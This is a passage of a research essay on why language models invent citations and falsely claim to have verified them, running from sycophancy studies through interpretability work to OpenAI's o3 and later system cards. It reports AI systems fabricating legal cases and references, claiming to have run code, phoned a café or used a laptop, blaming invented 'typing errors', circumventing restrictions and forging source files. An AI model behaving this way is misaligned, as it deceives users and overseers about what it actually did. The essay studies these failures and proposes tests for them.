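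The recognition test counted only false claims, so a model that answered "no" to every question about a factor or a flight would have scored 100%. The reference experiments don't have this problem because they included real titles, and a model that denied everything would have done no better than chance. The questions in the new session were also easier. Checking whether 13 divides 9677 is simpler than deciding whether 9677 is prime, so the gain cannot be entirely due to the clean context.

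### Why a new conversation changes the answer

When a user asks in a new session whether a case is real, the model has to base a "yes" on whatever it learned about the case in training. In the original conversation, the invented text is still in the context, and a "yes" only has to agree with that text.

*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes the effect in terms of associations between pieces of text, where a false premise or a repeated wrong answer in the context strengthens the association with the false continuation. This is also why the author question needs separate sessions. If the researchers had asked for the authors three times in one conversation, the model would probably have copied its first list twice, and the agreement would not have been evidence that the reference was real.

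An application could send the name of the case to the same model in a new session, without the invented opinion, and compare the answer with what the model says in the original conversation. Schwartz could have opened a new chat himself and asked what *Varghese* was about. He might still have got an invented answer, as Willison sometimes did, but asking several times would probably have produced different stories.

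### "Are you sure?"

The evidence so far suggests that models stick to what they have written. But research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, seems to show the opposite.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) put questions from five existing test sets to five assistants: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Llama 2 model. After each answer they replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. The assistants sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, even when they had stated high confidence in the correct one. *Are You Sure?* (2023) tested ten models on seven classification tasks and found that similar challenges made them change their answers 46% of the time on average.

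In one exchange in Sharma's paper, an assistant was asked for the largest rice producer in 2020 and correctly answered China. When challenged, it apologised and wrote that, "According to FAO data", the answer was India. (The FAO is the United Nations' food and agriculture agency.) ChatGPT also cited reputable sources for a false claim in the *Varghese* conversation, where it named Westlaw and LexisNexis, but it was defending its earlier answer rather than abandoning it.

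Human feedback probably explains some of why models give in to users. Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared for Anthropic, and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response people preferred. But no single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also preferred truthful responses, other things being equal. Training on such data would make a model more likely to agree with users, but wouldn't make it agree every time.

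Differences in what the user said explain much of the conflict with the snowballing results. Nobody objected in Zhang's experiments, so the model had only its own answer to be consistent with. Sharma's team told the model it was wrong, so the context contained two opposing statements, and training may have taught the model to give more weight to the user's.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview became more confident in an answer because they had chosen it, and resisted changing it. The same models also gave far more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed, in a way that does not fit the standard rules for updating on evidence. So a model that defends an invented case may also drop a real one as soon as a user disagrees.

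### What the wording does

A challenge can be a neutral question, an expression of doubt, or a claim that something else is true. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared doubt with counterclaims on small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Some challenges read "I think you are wrong are you sure?", while others began with "I think the answer is" and a specific answer. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's answer by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points, depending on the model and the test. That is a large effect for one added sentence, though some of it is to be expected, since a model can't easily adopt an answer that nobody has mentioned.

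The same experiments suggest that having already answered does not always make a model stick to its answer. On multiple-choice questions, the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B gave in to the user's opinion was 33.1 points higher when it had already answered than when the opinion came first. For Qwen3-4B, the rate was 20.2 points lower when it had already answered. Apparently the influence of earlier text differs between models, and in some of them an objection easily outweighs it.

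Gupta and colleagues also moved an instruction about how to format the answer from the challenge to the original question. This raised surrender by 19 points in one model and lowered it by 7.8 in another. The instruction's wording changed slightly, so the move may not be the only cause. Applications often supply formatting instructions, and developers might not know that these affect how the model responds when challenged.

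*It agrees because you pushed back*, a web article, summarises two further findings from 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute found almost no sycophancy when users phrased a claim as a question and markedly more when they asserted it. In the other study, a bare "are you sure?" made models much less likely to keep to a correct answer that the evidence supported. The findings are compatible if models respond to the doubt a message conveys, since people mostly ask "are you sure?" when they doubt the answer they were given.

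Schwartz's first two questions were mild by this standard. "Is varghese a real case" contains no assertion, and "What is your source" sounds like a routine request, so ChatGPT was more likely to defend its answer than retract it in response to either question. But it also defended the other cases when his last question raised the possibility that they were fake, so wording can't fully explain its responses. It is also doubtful that these results apply to his exchange, because the challenge experiments used trivia, mathematics and similar questions with known answers, and none challenged a model about a court case it had invented.

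ChatGPT could have backed down without recognising that the case was fake. Claude 1.3 would presumably have apologised for *Varghese*, but it apologised for nearly everything. Testing recognition requires challenging the model about real and invented references in the same words and checking whether it gives up the invented ones more often.

### Newer models as citation checkers

Newer models still invent references when they can't search. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found fabricated references in 10.2% of responses from the best model and 98.4% from the worst. For the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%, and only 31.8% of their responses were correct in every detail checked. The models rarely repeated parts of fake references already circulating in the literature and generally invented different ones. The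 author-list method relies on this, though the study did not test detection.

Two other studies from 2026 asked current models to judge references. The models had not invented most of these references themselves, so the results are only indirect evidence of whether a model can recognise its own inventions.

Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, took real references and altered a detail such as the title, an author or the year. Given the altered references as structured data, GPT-5.5 flagged 96.7% as false, Claude 4.7 Opus 86.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 46.3%. GPT-5.5 also flagged 60 of 1,023 genuine references as false. Claude caught 99.5% of wrong identifiers but only 54.5% of wrong author lists. If the chatbots searched the web during the test, these scores reflect search as well as memory.

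*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on both altered references and errors found in real manuscripts. GPT-5.2's F1 score, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of accusations that are correct, fell from 0.955 on the altered references to 0.331 on the real errors. The raw counts show that missed fakes account for little of the drop, so it is weak evidence that the model is much worse at catching real-world fakes.

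| Checker | Test set | Fakes caught | Real references called fake | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Altered references | 2,284 of 2,500 | 0 of 3,586 | 0.955 |
| GPT-5.2 | Real manuscripts | 366 of 467 | 1,379 of 2,889 | 0.331 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Altered references | 2,475 of 2,500 | 3,364 of 3,586 | 0.594 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Real manuscripts | 349 of 467 | 756 of 2,889 | 0.444 |

GPT-5.2 still caught 78% of the fakes in real manuscripts, down from 91%. Its F1 would have been about 0.88 if it had called no genuine references fake. But it called almost half of them fake, which accounts for nearly all of the remaining drop in F1. These errors also lowered the score more because fakes were rarer in the real manuscripts (14% of references, against 41% in the altered set).

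References in real manuscripts are messy, with abbreviated journal names and missing fields, and GPT-5.2 may treat this as a sign of forgery. That wouldn't explain the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which called 94% of the genuine references fake in the clean set and only 26% in the messy one. Shi's team describes the results on the two sets as strongly consistent, but that is difficult to see in these rows. Each model probably has its own threshold for calling a reference fake, which shifts with the reference's format in ways nobody has explained.

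A lawyer who asked such a checker about a real case could therefore get a confident answer that the case was fake. Shi and colleagues also looked at the web versions of some of the chatbots to find out why the chatbots did so poorly. Even when explicitly told to look things up, the chatbots did not reliably run a search that anyone could verify, and the source of their evidence was unclear.

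## What happens inside a model when it invents a source

The experiments so far judged models by what they wrote. Interpretability researchers instead record the numbers inside the network while it writes, then change some of them and see how the output changes. This can reveal whether a model detects that a name is unfamiliar before it answers, and whether that affects the answer.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, produces particular words. A single artificial neuron is usually involved in many unrelated tasks, so its activity is hard to interpret. The researchers therefore built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often go with something recognisable, such as the state of Texas. They used the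 copy to trace which features had contributed to a given word, then tested the result by strengthening or weakening those features in the real model.

### Declining by default

Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". The model had no information about anyone with that name, so the answer was a guess. When the researchers asked the same question in the chat format, the model's reply was an apology that it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

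A group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. These seem to activate in response to any chat prompt, so the assistant declines by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates features for familiar people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

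When the researchers activated the familiar-name and known-answer features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Weakening the known-answer features in the Jordan question sometimes made it reply with words like "Underspecified". These interventions are better evidence than the tracing, which relied on the approximate copy. But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. The researchers also had to push features far beyond their original levels to get interesting effects, and they concluded they had found only part of the mechanism.

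The same features can lead the model to give a false source. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined to answer. Some of the familiar-name and known-answer features from the Jordan question were also active in the Karpathy question, though more weakly. Substantially weakening them made the model decline to answer, and activating them in the Batson question made it invent an answer.

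Recognising Karpathy's name was apparently enough to switch off the model's tendency to decline, whether or not it knew what he had written. Something similar may have happened when Schwartz asked ChatGPT for cases, since bankruptcy and the Montreal Convention would be familiar topics to a model trained on legal text. But this is a guess about an older model from another company. The errors also differ, because the model credited Karpathy with a real paper that someone else wrote, while ChatGPT invented the *Varghese* case. The researchers got satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried and published a selection of the successes, so nobody knows how many invented references arise this way.

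Once a model has started to answer, it has to fill in the details, and it may calculate some of them. Lindsey's team found that a feature that helps add numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in reference lists. In one list, the model predicted the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* by combining the volume number with features for the journal's founding date, around 1960. It predicted 1995. When the researchers swapped in a feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

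This may help explain why the fake precedents in *Varghese* had dates that fit their volume numbers. A model that has learned roughly which volumes go with which years could produce those dates without remembering any of the cases, although the rule would have to be different because law reports don't come out at one volume a year. A date that fits the volume number is therefore poor evidence that the model has recalled a real document.

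### The same signal in open models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found a similar signal in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, two families of models that anyone can download (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted something as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

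In Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, a "known" feature was active on "Yellow Submarine" and an "unknown" feature was active on "Turquoise Submarine", a Beatles song that doesn't exist. Both features worked across all four categories. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version decline to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown things, while removing it made the model decline much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model decline only slightly less often. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

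This test is fairly independent, with different models and researchers, but the results don't fully agree. Strengthening the "unknown" feature was enough to make Gemma decline a question about a famous basketball player, but it was not enough for Claude. Ferrando's team used a strong intervention, about twice the size of the network's normal activity at that point, so the difference may come from the method as much as the model.

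Ferrando and his colleagues also asked the model, yes or no, whether it was sure it knew a particular player or film. It leaned towards "yes" even for things it did not know. Strengthening the familiarity features shifted the answer in the expected direction, but only slightly. So the signal that strongly affects whether Gemma attempts a question has much less effect on its answer when someone asks whether it knows the subject. That is discouraging for a user who asks "Is that case real?", although Gemma 2 2B is tiny by current standards.

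The signal also tracks familiarity rather than truth. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, an undated forum post that extends this work to other languages, reports that the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic. The interventions still work despite this error. A fake case repeated on many websites could presumably become familiar in the same way.

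### Neurons for wrong titles and wrong authors

A model can get one part of a reference right and another wrong. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) collected about 108,000 references by asking nine open models for sources on 50 computer science topics. They checked each part of every reference against OpenAlex, a public index of research, and had a model with web search review the doubtful cases. Two experts agreed with 93% of the resulting labels in a sample of 200.

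Author names were the least accurate part of the references. When a prompt asked for 15 references, no model got the authors right more than 14% of the time. The citation style made no measurable difference.

The researchers then studied one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in more detail. They fed its finished references back into it and trained simple classifiers to predict from its internal activity whether each part of a reference was wrong. On new topics, the classifiers reached an AUC between 0.81 and 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing. So when the model rereads its own false reference, its internal activity contains information about the error. But a classifier trained on one part was nearly useless on the others (0.46 to 0.59), so the model does not seem to have a single signal for "this reference is fake".

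Next, Chen's team looked for individual neurons whose activity predicted an error. They found between 30 and 224 for each part, out of about 1.77 million. To test whether these neurons caused errors, they set the activity to zero or multiplied it by four and had the model write new references. The table shows how often each part was correct when they altered that part's own neurons. (The venue is the journal or conference, and a DOI is a permanent identifier for a publication.)

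| Part | Neurons | No change | Set to zero | Multiplied by four | Random neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 76.3% | 82.8% | 4.7% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 78 | 17.5% | 23.7% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Year | 129 | 48.5% | 46.5% | 27.7% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 51 | 41.2% | 35.1% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 30 | 54.6% | 55.2% | 38.1% | 49.1% |

Setting the neurons to zero raised title accuracy by 6.5 percentage points and author accuracy by 6.2. DOIs barely changed, and years and venues got worse. Each condition used about 100 references (two styles, ten topics and five references per prompt), so a gain of six points is about six references. More than three quarters of the author lists were still wrong.

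Chen and colleagues emphasise that their chosen neurons did better than random ones, which is true for every part except the venue. The p-value across all five parts is 0.062, just above the usual threshold, but a test on five parts has little power. The effects of amplification are much larger but harder to interpret. Multiplying the title neurons by four also reduced correct authors to zero and correct DOIs to 2.4%, which looks more like general damage than a problem with titles. The random control only tested switching neurons off, so amplifying any 224 neurons might do similar harm.

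I take this as moderate evidence that particular neurons contribute to wrong titles and authors in one model, and weak evidence for the other parts. Nobody has tested court citations this way. A case name, a volume number and a docket number could well depend on different neurons too.

### Why "how did you find this?" gets a story

Lindsey's team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. Inside the network, one pathway had estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. The model then combined the two results. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

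The explanation describes a correct way to add the numbers, but the network used a different one. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain addition and to add in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating the many explanations in its training texts, while it learned to add through adjustments to its internal connections, which no text describes.

Lawyers usually answer "How did you find this case?" by naming a database and perhaps a search term, so the model will tend to do so too. "I guessed a likely name and a volume number to go with it" might be closer to the truth, but lawyers almost never write that about a case.

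The study also contains an example closer to a false report of checking. The model had to work out the cosine of 23,423, which it could not do directly, and it claimed to have used a calculator it did not have. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation inside the network and concluded that the model was probably guessing, though their method could have missed one. When the prompt included an answer that a person had supposedly worked out by hand, the model worked backwards from that answer to find intermediate steps that would lead to it.

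The model mentioned the calculator before anyone had challenged it, so a model can falsely report using a tool without a suspicious user provoking it. But the analysis covers where the number came from and doesn't identify which features made the model write that it had used a calculator. Those features are the ones relevant to "I double-checked".

### What models can report about themselves

Later experiments suggest that models have a little access to their own workings, though the addition example might suggest they have none. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, work that Anthropic announced in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), Lindsey (2026) recorded the activity that goes with a word such as "bread", added it to the network during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model if it detected an injected thought.

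At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected word about 20% of the time. None of the publicly released Claude models Lindsey tested reported an injected thought in 100 trials where nothing was injected. He stresses that "failures of introspection remain the norm".

Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on a model that defends an earlier answer. He showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but filled in the reply himself with an unrelated word such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. If he had added the activity for "bread" while the model was reading the original sentence, it more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Adding the activity for a different word, or adding the activity for "bread" only after the reply, did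 not have the same effect.

The text of the conversation was the same in each version, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its earlier internal activity. A model asked about a previous reply therefore has a little more than the earlier text to go on. As it rereads the conversation, it produces internal activity for each earlier word, which it can use when processing later words. The model still invented its reason for writing "bread".

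In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald found a similar split between noticing and explaining in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The models often noticed an injected thought but named the wrong one. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". The models seem to detect that something is unusual and then fill in a common word. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with an influential psychological theory by Nisbett and Wilson, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up an account of what it was. Even the noticing was not entirely reliable. At one setting, Qwen with an injected thought answered yes 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

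Post-training has a large effect on these reports. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma 3 27B before post-training claimed to detect injected thoughts about 40% of the time, whether or not there were any. The post-trained version made no false claims, but at a low injection strength it detected only 10.8% of injections. When the researchers removed the activity associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false claims to 7.3%. They suspect post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts, which also suppresses some correct reports. The circuit they found resembles the one for unfamiliar names, in that the model answers "No" unless other features suppress that answer.

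Some researchers doubt that any of this counts as introspection. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that models cannot reliably tell a change to their internal activity from a change to their input, so they may only be detecting that something is odd. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment that trained models to make choices using random weights, such as how much each feature of a product matters. The weights the models reported correlated with the real ones at about 0.5. But the models could have stored facts about their preferences during training and repeated them without observing any decision.

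Whether "introspection" is the right word matters less to a user asking about a court case. To answer "Did you remember this case or make it up?", a model would need some access to its own workings, and the evidence suggests that such access is unreliable. "Did you search for it?" should be much easier to answer, because the context shows whether a search took place, unless the application has removed the record. When the record is available, poor introspection does not explain why a model falsely reports a search.

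### Does a false report of checking have the same cause?

These results are good evidence that some causes of invented references lie inside the model. When researchers kept the question the same but changed the network's activity, the model gave a different answer about a paper or an unknown athlete. The evidence does not yet support extending this conclusion to the claim "I double-checked", even though the same model writes both that claim and the invented references.

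The features that stop the model from inventing an answer don't determine whether it describes its own checking truthfully. Very similar "can't answer" features produced two refusals. When the model declined to name Michael Batkin's sport, it wrote that it "cannot find a definitive record", which suggests a search that never happened. It also declined to name a paper by Batson, writing that it could not do so confidently "without verifying the information", which correctly implies that it had not checked.

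Chen's results support the same conclusion. If the signals that indicate a wrong title barely help predict a wrong author in the same reference, there is little reason to expect them to control what the model says it did. A model can also falsely claim to have checked a real case with a familiar name.

The invented citation and the false claim to have checked it could still share a cause. Once familiar-name features have suppressed the tendency to decline, the model may be more likely to write whatever a confident assistant would, including a claim to have checked. Testing this would require an open model and an application that logs every search. Researchers could write the model's earlier reply themselves, with real citations in half the conversations and invented ones in the rest, and include a real search result in half of each group. They would then ask "Did you look that up?" while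 strengthening or weakening the familiarity features.

The earlier reply has to stay fixed because the intervention might otherwise change the citation, which could itself change the model's answer. In separate runs, the researchers would measure how the same intervention affects the number of invented cases. If it reduced inventions but left false reports of searching unchanged, the two would have at least partly different causes. If it reduced both, a shared cause would be more plausible, provided that altering random features did not have the same effect and the model had not started answering "no" to everything. The conversations with real searches would help detect a shift toward "no", because the correct answer there is "yes".

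This would not identify what causes the report itself, but a variation on the "bread" experiment might. Researchers could record the network's activity in conversations with a real search, subtract the activity recorded in matched conversations without one, and add the difference to a conversation in which no search took place. If the model then claimed more often to have searched, its reports would depend at least partly on an internal trace of searching, and researchers could look for what produces that trace when there was no search. If adding the difference at several strengths and layers did not change the claims, they would more likely come from the wording of the conversation and the character the model plays. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct would be a reasonable starting point because its weights are public and Chen and colleagues have already located candidate citation neurons in it.

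## OpenAI's o3, 2025: a model reports running code it could not run

Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have used a calculator came from a single experiment. In April 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, described many more claims of this kind in *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model*. Transluce tested an early version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, without giving it a tool for running code, so any claim by o3 in those tests that it had run a program was false. The evidence from the *Varghese* conversation is less clear, because the dates leave a small chance that ChatGPT could browse the web.

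### A wrong number and a typing error

One of the conversations was about modular arithmetic, which works with the remainder left after dividing by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 gives 2, because 14 divided by 12 leaves 2. Large numbers are tedious to work through by hand but easy for a short program. Each problem has only one right answer, so a user with a computer can check it.

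o3 gave 505690622 as the output of code it had supposedly run, and claimed to have re-verified the result three times. The user had got 408138267. Faced with that number, o3 conceded that its own was wrong and blamed a typing error.

o3's claim that it made a typing error is as false as its claim that it ran the program. It implies that the code ran and produced the right number, which o3 then miscopied. So o3 admitted that the number was wrong while still claiming to have run the code. A user might even find this reassuring, since miscopying an output is a much smaller fault than inventing one.

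In the challenge experiments described earlier, models adopted a user's answer more readily when the user named one, as this user did. But a different number contradicts only the model's result, so a model can accept the user's number and still defend its claim to have run code.

o3 could have gone over the sum more than once in its chain of thought. That would make its claim of three re-verifications true in a loose sense, but its claim to have run code would still be false.

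### An automated interrogator

Transluce looked for false claims with both human testers and an automated system. In the automated system, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet talked to the model under test, tried to draw out false claims, and graded the conversations. Transluce collected between 400 and 2,000 conversations per setting and compared five models.

o3 claimed 71 times to have used a laptop outside the chat. These claims are more revealing than the ones about code. "I ran this in Python" is true in some applications, so a model could write it because it had misjudged which application it was in. No chatbot application comes with a laptop on the side. Programmers do write such things about their own work, though, and the sentence looks like a close relative of the claim to have found *Varghese* on Westlaw.

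The investigator was meant to elicit false claims, so its success rate measures how easily a model can be led into one, which may be far from how often ordinary users encounter one. Transluce also urges caution in comparing the five models. The investigator may be better at provoking o3 than other models, so a low success rate could mean that a model is more honest or only that the questions were poorly suited to drawing false claims from it.

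Users found similar behaviour in the version of o3 that OpenAI released, and Mowshowitz collected their reports in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*. When one user was looking for a place to get oatmeal, o3 claimed to have made several phone calls within eight seconds to confirm details about a café. Another user asked for the source of a statistic about Fulbright scholarships, and o3 cited private chats and in-person question sessions, among other things. When a third questioned some details about Airbnb hosts, o3 admitted that it had made them up. These are anecdotes from annoyed customers and can't give a rate, but they make it unlikely that the problem was peculiar to Transluce's set-up.

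### What training may have rewarded

Transluce suggested several causes, two of which concern training alone.

Developers train reasoning models partly by rewarding correct final answers. Suppose o3 gets a remainder right during training. If the reward depends only on the number, o3 receives the same reward whether it says "I worked this out step by step" or "I ran this in Python", regardless of which is true. This kind of training doesn't discourage false accounts of the work, but it doesn't obviously encourage them either.

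Raters who cannot verify a claimed action could encourage a model to make false claims. Halstead and Westover describe a model that has reached an answer without using the method the user requested and has little time left. It can start again, admit that it used another method, or falsely claim to have followed the instructions. The reward model, a network that scores replies during training, receives the reply but not the chain of thought, so all else being equal, it will score the false claim highest.

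The qualifier "all else being equal" matters here, as Halstead and Westover acknowledge. The reply itself may show that the claim is false, for instance if the answer is wrong in a way that the requested method could not produce. The argument is strongest where the reply contains no trace of the method, as with a claim like "I double-checked."

OpenAI gives a similar explanation in its system card for GPT-5, the safety report it published with the model. It says that models may learn to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, because a successful attempt earns a high reward. OpenAI also concedes in the card that o3 "would sometimes make false claims about actions it had taken".

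### Where the model and the application meet

The other two suggested causes are harder to assign to the model or the application.

o3 learned to work with tools, and Transluce tested it without them. During training, a hard calculation would often lead to a tool call, then a result, then a sentence reporting that result. If the application offers no tool, the call and the result drop out, but the model may still have the habit of writing the sentence. In an application with a working code tool, the same habit could have produced a true report. The mismatch is a property of the pair, and either side could reduce it. OpenAI could train the model to notice when a tool is missing, and a developer could supply the tool or state in the system prompt that there is none.

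The mismatch explains claims to have run Python much better than it explains the laptop, which no training environment is likely to have included.

The last suggested cause is the removal of earlier chains of thought. o3 is one of the older models that do not get their earlier reasoning back by default. When the user asks how o3 got 505690622, the context contains the question, the number and the statement that code produced it. Any working that led to the number has been removed, and not by the model.

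Suppose o3 did the sum in its chain of thought and dropped a digit halfway. It could have found the mistake during that turn. In the next turn, it has only the finished reply, which mentions a program, so "I made a typing error when I copied the output" is a fairly natural way to reconcile the wrong number with the rest of the text.

The deletion isn't enough to blame the application for o3's story about a typing error, because it only removed the true explanation. Even without a record of its reasoning, o3 could have honestly answered, "I can no longer see how I worked this out." The deletion can help explain o3's later defence, but not the first false report, which o3 wrote while its reasoning for the turn was still in the context. Training or the missing tool has to account for that report.

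### Which of these causes researchers have tested

*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) is the most direct test of the training explanations. It measures "tool hallucination" with a benchmark that gives a model either no tool or only unsuitable ones. In the first of four experiments, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason about tasks with tools, and its tool hallucinations increased. To check whether the model had merely become too used to calling tools, they trained on mathematics alone, without tools, and the hallucinations still increased.

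The simple mismatch explanation doesn't easily account for that second result, because solving equations without tools can't teach a model to expect a tool. A model may, however, have already learned to expect one before the extra training began.

The researchers then looked at distillation, where one model learns to imitate another's output, and at models whose reasoning mode a user can switch on and off. In both cases, enhanced reasoning was associated with more tool hallucination. After further controls, they concluded that the increase is tied more closely to reasoning itself than to reinforcement learning in general. If they are right, rewards for correct final answers can't be the full explanation either, because switching on a reasoning mode involves no rewards.

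I would apply this to o3 with some care, because trying to call a tool that doesn't exist is a different error from reporting afterwards that the tool worked. The application can detect the first error because it receives a call it can't carry out, but it receives the false report only as text.

OpenAI tested a remedy on gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. It gave the model tasks that it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting so. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle that the model could not remove, such as missing network access. Some required a tool that OpenAI had disabled or had set to return error codes. Others lacked something essential, such as the image that a question referred to. The task designers knew what the model could and could not have done, which an ordinary rater does not know.

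In tests with broken browsing tools, o3 gave deceptive responses 61% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 11%. Since the tools were broken for both models, this is good evidence that training has a large effect on what a model writes when a tool fails. It is weaker evidence about what caused o3's behaviour, because OpenAI changed many other things between the two models, and training can reduce a behaviour without reversing its original cause.

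The improvement was also largest on evaluations that look a lot like gpt-5-thinking's training tasks. On AbstentionBench, an outside test of whether a model declines questions it can't properly answer, the share of such questions it declined rose only from 44% to 53%. Learning to admit that a browser is broken apparently carries over only partly to admitting other gaps in knowledge.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of deleting the chain of thought. To test it, a developer could take conversations in which a model has just given a calculated answer and make two copies of each, one with the reasoning and one without. The developer would then ask "Did you run that code?" many times in each copy. Since the copies would otherwise be identical, any difference in how often the model answers falsely would be due to the deletion. GPT-5.6 models can receive earlier reasoning, which should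 make the comparison fairly easy to set up.

### How often later models do it

The table gives OpenAI's published rates for tests in which something was missing. The first three rows give the share of responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive. The last row, from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), gives the share of final messages that did not mention that the search tool was unavailable.

| What was missing | Earlier model | Later model |
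|---|---|---|
| A working browsing tool | o3: 61% | gpt-5-thinking: 11% |
| Something needed to finish a coding task | o3: 47% | gpt-5-thinking: 17% |
| The image in a question about an image | o3: 87% | gpt-5-thinking: 9% |
| Any search tool, at maximum reasoning effort | GPT-5.6 Sol: 77.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 1.6% |

The rows come from different tests, so although GPT-5.6 Sol came out after GPT-5, they don't show that OpenAI nearly solved the problem, lost the solution and then found it again. A model fails the newer test if it answers from memory without mentioning the missing tool, even if it never claims to have searched. Failing to say that no search took place is a milder fault than inventing one, but a user who asked for a search may well come away with the same false belief.

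Other evidence, however, suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was a step backwards. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI found that the model circumvented restrictions and sometimes lied to users, far more than GPT-5.5 did. About 0.25% of replayed coding tasks from OpenAI employees involved serious misbehaviour. That figure includes uploading sensitive data as well as making up research results, so the rate for false reports alone can be no higher.

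The size of Astra's improvement depends on the version of the test. When OpenAI first published the card, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate on the broken search tool was ten times Astra's. In figures from later that September, after OpenAI slightly updated its tests, Sol's rate was nearly 49 times Astra's. With a simulated time budget instead of maximum reasoning effort, Astra failed between 2.5% and 3.3% of the time, still far below Sol's rate.

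OpenAI also tested whether models working on coding tasks falsely reported completed actions, tool access, verification or work still running in the background. These false reports are the closest match to what Transluce found. GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI picked tasks that were likely to provoke dishonesty, so the rates should not carry over to everyday use.

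Rates from everyday use are lower, even though they cover every kind of deception. In evaluating GPT-5, OpenAI ran an automated monitor over the chains of thought in a representative set of conversations. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. On a labelled set of conversations, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. The share of correct flags could be lower in real traffic if deception is rarer there. gpt-5-thinking decided not to cite sources more often than o3 when the system prompt required them, though in many of those cases there was nothing relevant to cite.

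By late November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) was already reviewing the system card of Astra's successor in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, he reports that honesty improved in that Anthropic model, most of all in work where the model acts on its own. His summary gives no rate for false reports of tool use, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's numbers.

### Outside tests and forged evidence

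Most of these figures come from the company that sells the models. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) is an independent check on AI agents, models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. "Upward" deception means deceiving the person who assigned the task. On one measure in the paper's first task, rates ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1, the best result, to 97.5% for Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the worst. GPT-5's rate was 62.5%, more than twice that of the older GPT-4.1.

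GPT-5 did much better on two of the other tasks, and the researchers think this is probably because OpenAI trained it against deception. Together with the weak gain on AbstentionBench, this suggests that the training worked well in situations like the ones OpenAI had built and much less reliably elsewhere.

The same study found that some agents created a source file themselves when they could not download one, and even GPT-5 did so frequently. This goes further than anything in the *Varghese* exchange on Schwartz's phone, because a suspicious user who asks to see the file can open it.

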